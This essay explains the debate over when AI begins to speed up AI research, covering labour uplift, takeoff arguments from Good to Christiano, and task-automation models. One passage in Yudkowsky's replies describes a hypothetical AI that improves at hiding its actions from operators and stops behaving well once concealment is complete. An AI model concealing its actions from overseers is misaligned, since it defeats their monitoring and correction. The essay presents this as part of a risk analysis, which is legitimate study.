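# Gradual or sudden: how AI begins to speed up AI research

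## The feedback loop and what its start could mean

AI research automation is the use of AI systems for tasks in AI research and development that people would otherwise do. Companies that build large AI models now use them to write code, fix the software that runs experiments, and carry out some of the experiments. This work produces better models, which can take on more of the work. Researchers call this a feedback loop. They disagree about when it starts, partly because they define its start differently.

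In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is such an activity, this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects Good's idea to the now-common term recursive self-improvement (RSI), which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised. Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything. He did not consider one that does some of the design work and leaves the rest to its makers, which is roughly the situation in late 2026.

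The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 is a convenient source for the current vocabulary. It describes AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation" and uses "recursive self-improvement" for the case where the whole process needs no human intervention. It considers how far and how fast the automation will go uncertain, and says progress could slow down as well as speed up. Experts disagree about this too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop in July 2025 on how far automation could go, and its *When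 AI Builds AI* (2026) records where the experts agreed and disagreed.

### From one model to the next

Four inputs go into a new model. Research labour is the work of having ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, usually on models much smaller than the final one. Training compute is the computing power that trains the final model. Data is the text, code, images and worked problems from which the model learns.

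AI helps with some of these inputs more than others. The blogger Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that an AI assistant speeds up research work but does not by itself bring a company more chips or more data. This is right about chips, at least in the short run, but less clearly right about data, since models now write some of the material their successors train on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, count such synthetic data as part of AI software, along with training algorithms, adjustments after the main training run, and better ways of using computing power while a model works on an answer. Improvements in these areas, which need no extra computing power, are called software progress. An example would be a training method that reaches last year's test scores with a third of the compute.

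Suppose a company finishes a model in January. Its staff use the model for their own coding and experiments, and by March they have tried more ideas than they could have alone, up to the limit of their experiment compute. Most of the ideas fail. A few make training more efficient, and the company uses these in its next big training run, which starts in April. Davidson and colleagues put the length of such a run at about three months as of early 2025, and regard it as the main delay in the loop, although post-training (adjusting a model after its main run) takes much less time. In July the company has a better model, which its staff use for the next round of research.

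Slower loops run through hardware. AI can help design better chips, but factories need many months to adopt a new design and produce enough chips. AI may one day also help build the factories, but that takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to be automated first, because all of its work happens on computers and the companies can observe it directly. Most of the current argument is about that loop.

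### Measuring how much AI helps

Effective compute combines hardware and software progress in a single measure. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress, so a company that trains with ten times the computing power and methods three times as efficient has raised its effective compute thirtyfold.

Effective compute describes what goes into a model, so researchers need tests to find out how good the model is. A capability index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version called the AECI. If a company's best model gains ten points on such an index one year and twenty the next, its yearly progress on that index has doubled. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled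 person, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent success finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Two measures of AI's help to research are easy to confuse but very different. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers, with computing power held fixed. At an uplift of ten, a research staff does in one month what would otherwise take ten. The overall speed-up is the pace of capability progress divided by what the pace would be without AI help. At a speed-up of two, a normal year's gains take six months.

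In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much software progress must speed up to produce a given overall speed-up. She starts from an overall speed-up of about two times. This is close to the central estimate for Anthropic by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. If software normally supplies half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to triple for total growth to double (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to be only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens this to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

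Labour is only one input to software progress, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, an economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With labour and experiment compute weighted equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it on the same compute takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the current uplift is about ten.

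She calls this very uncertain, and the equal weighting is a simplification. If labour counted for only a third, tripling software progress would take an uplift of 27. But as long as research needs anything besides labour, the uplift has to be larger than the speed-up it produces. In the same simple model, with software supplying half of normal growth, a labour uplift of 1.5 raises the overall pace by only about 11 per cent. The early loop could therefore be hard to notice from benchmark scores, even if staff were already getting 50 per cent more work done.

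### Four events that people call the start

The term RSI doesn't help determine when the loop starts. According to the security company Fluid Attacks, the journalist Matthew Hutson found people using it for anything from a fully autonomous loop to almost any case of technology helping to build technology. That range includes at least four different events.

The loop's start could mean first help, the point at which AI does any AI research task. Nobody can date it, because the date depends on what counts as help. The 2026 essay *RSI for AI* mentions people who "shout 'RSI' when code autocompletes", and by that standard the loop started years ago without anyone noticing.

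A measurable speed-up occurs when AI help changes the pace of progress enough to show in the data. This can happen long after AI first helps, because a modest uplift barely changes the pace. Establishing it requires comparing a company's pace with the pace it would have had without AI, which nobody observes directly. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about this kind of speed-up, and Linch uses that estimate to place the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of RSI.

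Another possibility is self-acceleration. Davidson and colleagues say that progress accelerates when each step forward in capability, as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, comes sooner than the one before. Suppose such steps used to take 24 months and AI help cuts this to 12. Progress is accelerating if the next steps take 8 months and then 5, but if they also take 12, it has only become faster. Davidson and colleagues would call a large enough one-off speed-up an intelligence explosion even if no acceleration follows, so readers can't tell from that phrase which event an author means either. Whether self-acceleration can begin while people still do part of the work depends on what economists' models imply about a critical share, the automated share of research tasks above which software progress accelerates itself with compute held fixed.

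Full automation is the point at which people are no longer needed. AISI reserves the term RSI for this, as does *RSI for AI*, which calls a loop that needs a human to close it "human-directed acceleration". Anthropic uses the term similarly, according to Fluid Attacks, and says it has not reached that point. Experimental evidence also suggests that people are still needed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. This early version of the test covered only one technique, but it directly examined the kind of work that people still do.

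Some disagreements are about words, which becomes clear once we distinguish these events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relies on the same METR estimate as Linch but describes "full RSI" as still ahead, possibly less than a year away. Linch considers RSI already under way, but the two could agree on every fact and just be using "RSI" for different events.

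Other disagreements are real, and treating the acceleration of AI research and its full automation as one event can hide a risk. METR (2026) argued in May that the argument in an Anthropic risk report missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also treats the speed-up before full automation separately from what happens afterward. Full automation doesn't guarantee continued acceleration. Davidson and colleagues expect an initial speed-up when AI takes over a feedback loop, but progress then slows again if each round of improvement contributes too little to the next.

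A person can consistently believe that AI's first help with research came gradually and that self-acceleration will come suddenly. Suppose AI takes over nine of every ten research tasks, one at a time over several years, but people still need a week to do the tenth, and every project has to wait for it. During that time, further improvement at the nine tasks hardly matters. When AI learns to do the tenth in an hour, the week's wait disappears and the pace of research jumps, even though AI took over the tasks smoothly. Someone else might think that AI help has already doubled the pace of progress but that self-acceleration will never come, because ideas get harder to find too quickly. To answer whether the loop starts gradually or suddenly, one first has to say which event is meant.

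### Why gradual does not mean slow

A change can be gradual, passing through intermediate values, without being slow. A quantity that doubles every two months never jumps, but after a year it is 64 times as large. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for the share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. By those figures, the share rose gradually but quickly, from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in five months.

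Davidson and colleagues make the distinction exact by comparing how much faster AI progress would be with 1 per cent more human researchers and with 1 per cent more AI workers. They say the transition to AI-driven progress begins when the effect of the extra AIs first exceeds a tenth of the effect of the extra humans, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths, though they admit that these cut-offs are arbitrary. The transition could take anything from months to decades. The pace of progress could double or grow a hundredfold in that time, and one cannot tell which from how long the transition takes. Even a quick transition would not happen overnight, because new models take time to train.

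A fast but gradual rise makes it hard to react in time, because there is no sudden jump to signal when to act and someone has to choose the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy organisation, expects recursive self-improvement to build up through compounding improvements, not in a single breakthrough. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* (2026) starts from the problem that experts have not agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

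### What present trends could reveal

Whether the loop starts at a threshold or builds steadily also affects how to read a chart of AI progress. If the threshold still lies ahead, every data point so far reflects what people achieved with growing amounts of computing power, so extending the line works only up to the threshold. If AI has instead been taking on a rising share of the work, part of the recent slope already comes from AI, and extending the line is more informative about later progress.

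How much more useful recent data are depends on how much feedback they contain. In a period when AI added 11 per cent to the pace, nine tenths of the slope still came from people, so the curve can hardly show what happens when AI does most of the work. If AI has since doubled the pace, half of the current slope is due to AI, and the last year of data is more useful for forecasting that stage than the previous five. But one year is a short record. More chips or staff can also bend a company's curve upwards, so a forecaster first has to work out how much of the bend is due to AI.

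Even if a doubling in the pace of progress is wholly due to AI, the pace could then hold steady or keep rising. If it stays at the doubled rate, the next two years bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace, and three years bring six. If it keeps doubling every year, two years bring nearly nine years' worth, and three bring about twenty. Mowshowitz, in what he calls a naive extrapolation, projects full RSI in under a year. Cotra, who also uses the word "naive", projects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year if the acceleration compounds.

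## Arguments for a threshold and for a gradual start

The oldest arguments about how the feedback loop would start, made long before anyone had data on it, put the start at a threshold. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that an "explosion" would come once a machine was "good enough" to design a better one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he set a much higher threshold, ultraintelligence.

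Good's 1965 argument assumes that such a machine exists and that it excels at designing machines. It also requires, though Good didn't say so, that machines get better at finding improved designs at least as fast as those designs get harder to find. Otherwise each machine improves on the last by a smaller amount, and the gains shrink toward zero. Good overlooked this possibility when he wrote "unquestionably." He also compared his machine with any single person, but it should be compared with a whole research field, which might still make faster progress than one very clever machine.

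I. J. Good expected little delay between a human-level machine and a far better one. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people already had an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the cost. He gave no calculation for this guess.

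He expected that, until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, people and computers working closely together would perform the best intellectual feats, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. But he gave these partnerships no part in designing the next machine. He expected only that their successes would attract large grants by about 1980. His threshold is therefore full automation, and he assumed that self-acceleration would come with it.

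### Reinvested gains and the crossover

In the posts he exchanged with Hanson in late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky placed the threshold at the point where an AI begins to accelerate its own improvement. People have improved their tools and science for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed almost the same. An AI that can change its own design has no such fixed part, so each improvement also makes it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky argued that this process will nearly always either die out or keep accelerating, because a steady pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

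The outcome then depends on how large the returns are. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called them "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains by putting its abilities into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He wanted each side to write down its own curve of returns so that historical observations could count against it. His favourite example was human evolution, in which natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to a chimpanzee-like ape, and the resulting animal could eventually build nuclear plants, although nothing in its past had selected for that. He concluded that a small change in design can sometimes bring a very large and broad gain in ability.

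Simple arithmetic shows why Yudkowsky expected a threshold. Suppose people make an improvement worth one point, and each later round of AI work yields *k* times the gain of the round before. The gains add up to two points if *k* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and a thousand if it is 0.999. If *k* is 1.001, the total grows without limit. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which an equally small difference decides whether the reaction dies out or grows.

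By the same arithmetic, an observer could miss the moment when *k* passes one. At a *k* of 1.001, the gain per round takes almost 700 rounds to double. If every round includes a three-month training run, that is more than 170 years. Crossing the threshold changes the eventual outcome, but the pace becomes dramatic only when *k* rises well above one or the rounds become very short. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month or even an hour, so he must have been assuming short rounds. A loop that still depends on training runs and human decisions cannot move that fast.

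In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described a different turning point, called the crossover. In his model, the rate at which a system improves equals the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Both people and the system contribute effort, and the crossover is the point after which the system contributes more. From then on, each improvement adds noticeably to the effort, so progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as fast. Like Good's argument, this one depends on an assumption about how quickly further improvements become harder.

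Bostrom's crossover does not require full automation. If the contributions of people and AI simply add up, it comes when the pace is twice what people would achieve alone, a large and measurable speed-up. METR's central estimate for Anthropic would put the company near the crossover already, while people still set its research priorities. (Bostrom wrote about a single system, so applying his model to a company and its successive AI models is a stretch.) The crossover is a useful marker, but the model gives no reason to expect a sudden jump there, because a system that contributes 49 per cent of the effort makes nearly the same progress as one that contributes 51 per cent.

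### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson, the economist on the other side of the 2008 debate, argued from economic history. He thought that AI's abilities would come from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, as in most technologies, and that firms would copy and trade them. A firm that uses its own products to improve them gains something, but it still gets most of what it needs from others. Computer makers have used computers to design computers for decades, and none has left the rest of the economy behind. On this view, AI's first help with research and the later speed-up are spread over many firms, and no single project has a threshold of its own.

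Hanson thought that AI would first arrive as human brains copied into computers, and that the economy would then grow much faster than it does now. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), considers Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. But the argument about many small contributions does not depend on copied brains, and Alexander says the AI researcher Paul Christiano took it over.

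In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that developers try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage. So before they have an extremely capable system, they will have a slightly less capable one that is nearly as useful, and people will use it. He also argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Both the speed-up in AI research and self-acceleration should then build up gradually.

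Christiano called this a slow takeoff. His test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so "slow" is relative. According to the research project AI Impacts, Bostrom used "slow" for a transition lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

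Christiano explained his reasoning about AI research more fully in September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. He treated research output as the sum of what people and AI contribute. Suppose people contribute 100 units a year, and AI's contribution starts at 12.5 and doubles every year. Total output is then 112.5 in the first year, followed by 125, 150, 200, 300 and 500. AI catches up with people in the fourth year. Annual growth in the total rises from 11 per cent to 33 per cent by then, and to 67 per cent two years later, without a sudden jump. AI's contribution still takes a year to double when it catches up. Christiano asked why AI should overtake people only when its ability doubles every ten seconds, if it could have done so earlier, when doubling took a year.

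In his picture, progress still becomes explosive. After AI has doubled the pace of the whole field, he suggested, the next doubling might take only six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. Real limits would interfere, but a gradual start is clearly compatible with an intelligence explosion.

Tom Davidson developed a similar picture in 2023. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander illustrates it by imagining that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, does 1 per cent of the work of creating a new AI. A better system might do 2 per cent, or 5, or 50, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything people can, would do all of it. On this picture, AI's help begins gradually almost by definition. The time from 5 per cent to 100 could still be short, because AI works much faster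 than people.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* section by section. He accepted that a worse version nearly always comes first, but thought that this often did not matter, because a system can contain 95 per cent of its successor's technology and have almost none of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contained little new AI technology, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact.

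He also argued that a smooth underlying measure can hide abrupt effects, because the surroundings have thresholds of their own. "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways", he wrote. One example is an AI that steadily gets better at hiding its actions from its operators. At 95 per cent concealment it has a strong reason to behave well, since the operators would probably catch it. At 100 per cent that reason disappears, so a gain of a few points changes its behaviour completely. He used vaccines to illustrate the opposite case, where a large gain in ability has almost no visible effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters when regulators take far longer to approve it.

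Yudkowsky agreed that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement, but he still asked why the gap should last years. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time by the standards of evolution. The gap in AI could be equally short by human standards.

Christiano's sum of human and AI work is an answer to this last objection if the pace of AI progress before the crossover can be measured. Yudkowsky doubted that it could, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of that progress would be. Christiano suggested tracking the computing power needed for a fixed task, which Yudkowsky thought would be nice to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. Researchers have since built measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Christiano's kind of forecast is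 easier to make now than in 2021. These measures don't resolve the concern about concealment, because a capability index could rise steadily even while a system's behavior changed.

The two also disagreed about AlphaGo. Christiano attributed its sudden success to money, since a large laboratory had taken over from the individual programmers who had been setting the standard in Go. He expected the jump to look ordinary on a chart that accounted for research spending, though he admitted that he did not know the history in much detail. He thought AI research would offer few opportunities for such jumps, because companies would already be spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars and would have found the easy gains.

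They also tried to frame a bet about Codex, but could not find terms that suited both. Christiano expected its income to start below $10 million a year and then double roughly every year. Yudkowsky said that he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Because his view allowed for all of these outcomes, any of them would be little evidence for or against it. The steady spread of AI coding tools since 2021 is what Christiano predicted, but it does not rule out a threshold later.

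One part of Yudkowsky's picture has held up less well. He said he would not be surprised if the decisive system turned out to be a strange and powerful prototype whose predecessors had never automated much AI research, either because they were bad at it or because big companies had not adopted them. Anthropic reports that AI now completes about a quarter of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. A prototype could still surprise everyone, but at Anthropic its predecessors would already have done a good deal of research.

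### Where "a worse version comes first" holds

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supplies some of the missing evidence. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals; a 2007 jump in computer chess, for example, equaled a little over five. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases, though its investigation was unfinished. It left out cases where a measure first rises above zero, and the first machine to do AI research with no human help would be such a case. However, AI Impacts argues that a first like this matters only if some broader measure jumps with it. Here, that measure would be the pace of AI progress.

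The claim that a worse version comes first is most reliable when many people are already working on the problem and a partial solution is useful by itself. Coding assistants meet both conditions. An assistant that writes only short functions saves a programmer some time, and one that can also fix bugs saves more. AI Impacts gives a similar reason for doubting that copying alone would cause a jump. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines at once, but most of those machines already have a player that is only slightly worse.

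The principle fails when the rest of a system is nearly useless without the missing part, as the first half of a word processor is without the second. In AI research, judgment about which results are worth pursuing might be such a part. If so, every project would have to wait for a person until AI could make those judgments itself, and the pace would then jump.

Christiano argued that people will be improving a process's output only modestly by the time they leave it completely, so their departure will not remove a sharp bottleneck. Companies have a strong reason to keep people from becoming one. If AI is bad at judging results, a company can let it follow up ten leads where a good researcher would have picked one. But the extra follow-ups use scarce compute, so this works better for experiments that need little of it. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's description fits neither the way cars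 replaced horses nor the way machines overtook people at Go.

The experiment by Owen and Bye is weak evidence for Christiano's view. AI achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, which is poor but better than nothing. This is what one would expect if AI could carry out the whole research process without human researchers, only less well. A single technique cannot show whether the same is true of harder judgments, such as which line of research to fund for the next year.

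A jump can also come from ability that nobody has been using. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started using it. Suppose a government bans AI from research work for three years while models keep improving for other purposes. When the ban ends, laboratories get three years of progress in research ability at once. A rule meant to slow the loop could therefore make its start more abrupt, unless it also slowed the models' improvement.

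The loop could also start but never have much effect. AI Impacts observes that feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate anything, so anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain why this loop is exceptional. It adds that even a real explosion would not strictly be a jump, since each step would come only a little faster than the one before, though the difference might not matter to people living through it.

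The arguments for a gradual start are therefore strongest for AI's first help and the early speed-up, where partial versions are useful and companies already use them. They are weaker for full automation, because the last tasks left to people may be the ones companies cannot work around. Self-acceleration depends mainly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which neither side in these debates measured.

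| View | Before the transition | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | People and computers do their best work together | A machine better than any person designs a better machine | Machines design all later machines, and human intelligence is far behind |
| Yudkowsky | Impressive systems, but world output stays on its usual trend | One system becomes great at improving itself, perhaps within a month or an hour | In his main expectation, everyone dies before economic growth has visibly sped up |
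| Bostrom | People do most of the work of improving the system | The system's own contribution overtakes theirs | Progress accelerates unless improvements become harder just as fast |
| Hanson | Many firms improve and trade their tools | Growth speeds up across the economy, with no project far ahead | A much faster economy that still has many competitors |
| Christiano | Coding assistants improve steadily and investment rises towards trillions of dollars | The pace of AI research doubles, then doubles again in less time | World output doubles in a year, after an earlier doubling that took four |
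| Davidson | AI does a few per cent of the work of creating new AI | Its share rises through a half | AI does all the work, and much faster than people did |

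## How the automated share of tasks changes research speed

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI learns to do the tasks that fill 50 of them. Even if AI finishes those tasks instantly, people still need 50 hours for the rest, so the project can go at most twice as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side.

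Let *f* be the share of the original hours that AI takes over, and let *s* be how many times as fast those tasks then go, counting the time people spend on instructions and checking. The human part still takes 1 − *f* of the original time and the AI part takes *f*/*s*, so the whole project runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. If *s* is very large, research goes twice as fast when *f* is 50 per cent, ten times as fast when it is 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast when it is 99 per cent. If *s* is ten, those figures fall to about 1.8, 5.3 and 9.2.

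| Share of the original hours that AI takes over | Research speed if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Research speed if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

If AI took over another tenth of the original work every year, at 100 times human speed, the pace of research would double in the first five years. It would rise from 4.8 to 9.2 times the original pace in the ninth year, and to 100 times in the tenth. AI would take over the same amount of work in year ten as in any other year, but anyone who watched only the pace would conclude that something special had happened. Gradual automation can therefore look like a threshold, even in a formula with no feedback.

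The jump at the end requires a very fast AI. At ten times human speed, the pace less than doubles in the tenth year. The jump also depends on what "steady" automation means. If *s* is large, the pace doubles each time the human share halves, from 50 per cent to 25, then 12.5. If the human share halved every year, the pace would double every year from the start, with no flat stretch. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes something closer to this halving pattern, in which every 1 per cent improvement in AI technology removes a fixed percentage of the tasks that only people can do, so some human tasks always remain.

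Published automation figures can't be put directly into the formula, because *f* is a share of the hours that research took before AI, and a company's current work is a different mix. For example, Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for the work that AI completes with only high-level supervision would give a speed-up of at most 1.35. That is too low because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, but some of the 26 per cent may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, which would make the estimate too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly argues that the share of lines of code written by AI is hard to convert into a speed-up.

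### How well one task can replace another

Amdahl's law holds if every project needs its tasks in a fixed proportion, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. Economists call such tasks perfect complements. Research is usually more flexible. A team that can produce code easily but has little time to think can run an automated search where it would once have reasoned its way to an answer. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures this flexibility. It is zero for perfect complements and rises as one task can more easily replace another.

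A formula in Kwa (2026), who uses such models to interpret Anthropic's code output, covers the whole range. It divides a researcher's time into coding and everything else. Let β be the share of time that coding took before AI, and *g* the factor by which AI speeds up coding. If the researcher then divides the time as usefully as possible, total output rises by a factor of

[β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

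Economists call this the constant-elasticity case because σ stays the same however much of each task the researcher does. Suppose β is one half, roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked, and AI makes coding ten times as fast.

With perfect complements (σ = 0), the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and output rises to 1.8 times its earlier level. The researcher now spends 9 per cent of the time coding and 91 per cent on the rest, and gets 1.8 times as much of both done.

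At σ = 1 the formula becomes *g*^β, the Cobb-Douglas case, and output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The researcher still codes for half the day and produces ten times as much code, with the same amount of everything else. Each extra piece of code adds less to output than the one before, but it always adds something.

In between, at σ = 0.5, output rises 2.3 times, and it can't rise more than fourfold however fast coding gets. When σ is above one, the tasks substitute for each other so easily that the researcher spends more time on the one that AI has sped up. At σ = 2, coding takes up 91 per cent of the day and output rises 5.5 times.

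| Elasticity of substitution | Output if coding is 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 1.50 | 5.5 | 500 | none |

When AI doubles coding speed, the four assumptions give answers too close for any realistic measurement of a company's output to distinguish. When AI speeds up coding a thousandfold, the answers differ by a factor of 250. Early experience with AI assistants is therefore weak evidence about σ, the number that most affects the later speed-up. Christiano's sum of human and AI contributions is the opposite extreme. It treats the two as perfect substitutes, so people never hold up AI's work.

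### Moving people to the remaining tasks

With perfect complements, the entire gain comes from reassigning people. A researcher who still spent half the day coding would produce ten times as much code but the same amount of everything else, and so would finish no more research than before. At σ = 0.5, keeping the original division of time cuts the gain from 2.3 times to 1.8. In the Cobb-Douglas case it makes no difference, because half and half is still the best division. Reassignment therefore matters a great deal when tasks can't replace one another, but it may be difficult in a real company. An engineer who used to write data-processing code may not be good at choosing research directions, so for a while a laboratory may gain less than Amdahl's law predicts.

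The speedup also depends on how much AI labour is available. In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory has a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. If the compute supplies nine times as much labour as the researchers do, the laboratory can use all of it once AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and total research effort reaches ten times its original level. If AI then learns to do the remaining 10 per cent, total effort stays the same, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks and people go back to helping with some of them.

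A laboratory may instead have plenty of AI labour that can do only some of the tasks. For this case, Tadepalli derives a ceiling of (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1−σ)) times the original research effort. At σ = 0.61, the value in the paper's calibration, a laboratory whose AI can do half of the tasks can reach at most about six times its original research effort, even with unlimited AI labour. If the AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. Tadepalli justifies treating tasks this way with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard growth models add up research labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If that is false, more copies of a weak model can't make up for the tasks it can't do.

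Amdahl's formula treats AI's speed and its share of the work as separate numbers, but they are linked when compute is fixed. The jump to 100 times the original research speed in the tenth year requires enough compute to supply a hundred times the original labour. A laboratory short of inference compute would see its research speed level off where the formula predicts a steep rise.

### From labour uplift to overall speed-up

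All of this concerns research labour, and a laboratory with ten times the labour doesn't improve its models ten times as fast. Two more steps lead from labour uplift to the pace of AI progress. Let *U* be the uplift, *a* the weight of labour in producing software progress (the rest belongs to experiment compute), and *w* the share of normal progress that comes from software. If both kinds of compute keep growing as they would have anyway,

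overall speed-up = (1 − *w*) + *w* × *U*^*a*.

The uplift of 4 to 9 that Cotra estimated in November 2026 comes from this formula, with *a* at one half and *w* between a half and two thirds. An uplift of 4 doubles software progress, which multiplies the overall pace by only 1.5 to 1.7. That is enough only if the real speed-up is less than double or if something besides AI labour supplied part of it. A full doubling from AI labour alone requires an uplift of 6 to 9 under the same assumptions.

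The result depends most on the weight *a*. Redwood Research sets it at 0.55 and assumes that software accounts for two thirds of AI progress. With these values, a fourfold uplift makes AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of about 5.3. But Redwood Research also considers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.7 if *a* is 0.7 and 21 if it is 0.3. If *a* is 0.3 and software accounts for only half of progress, the required uplift rises to 39.

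Anthropic seems to have assumed a labour weight near the low end. In the document that accompanied its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the company reported a productivity uplift of about four and estimated that doubling overall progress would need roughly ten times that, or about 40. That implies a labour weight of only 0.25 to 0.3. Redwood Research was very sceptical. With its own weights, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. It also suspected that the fourfold figure, which came from a staff survey, did not measure uplift in this sense.

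Company budgets offer some guidance on how much weight to give labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its weight. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. With a labour weight of one third, doubling the pace requires an uplift of 16 to 27, well above Cotra's range. But spending on training models differs from spending on research, so this is more a reason to doubt the equal weighting than a replacement for it.

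An uplift of ten means that the same researchers work ten times as fast. This would probably speed up research much more than employing ten times as many people, who would duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. According to *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, full automation could replace the few hundred people who work on software at a leading laboratory with the equivalent of millions. If that is a ten-thousandfold increase, Cotra's equal weighting gives a hundredfold gain in software progress. The estimates Forethought reports for the initial gain are much lower, from 2 to 20 times, though it calls them very speculative.

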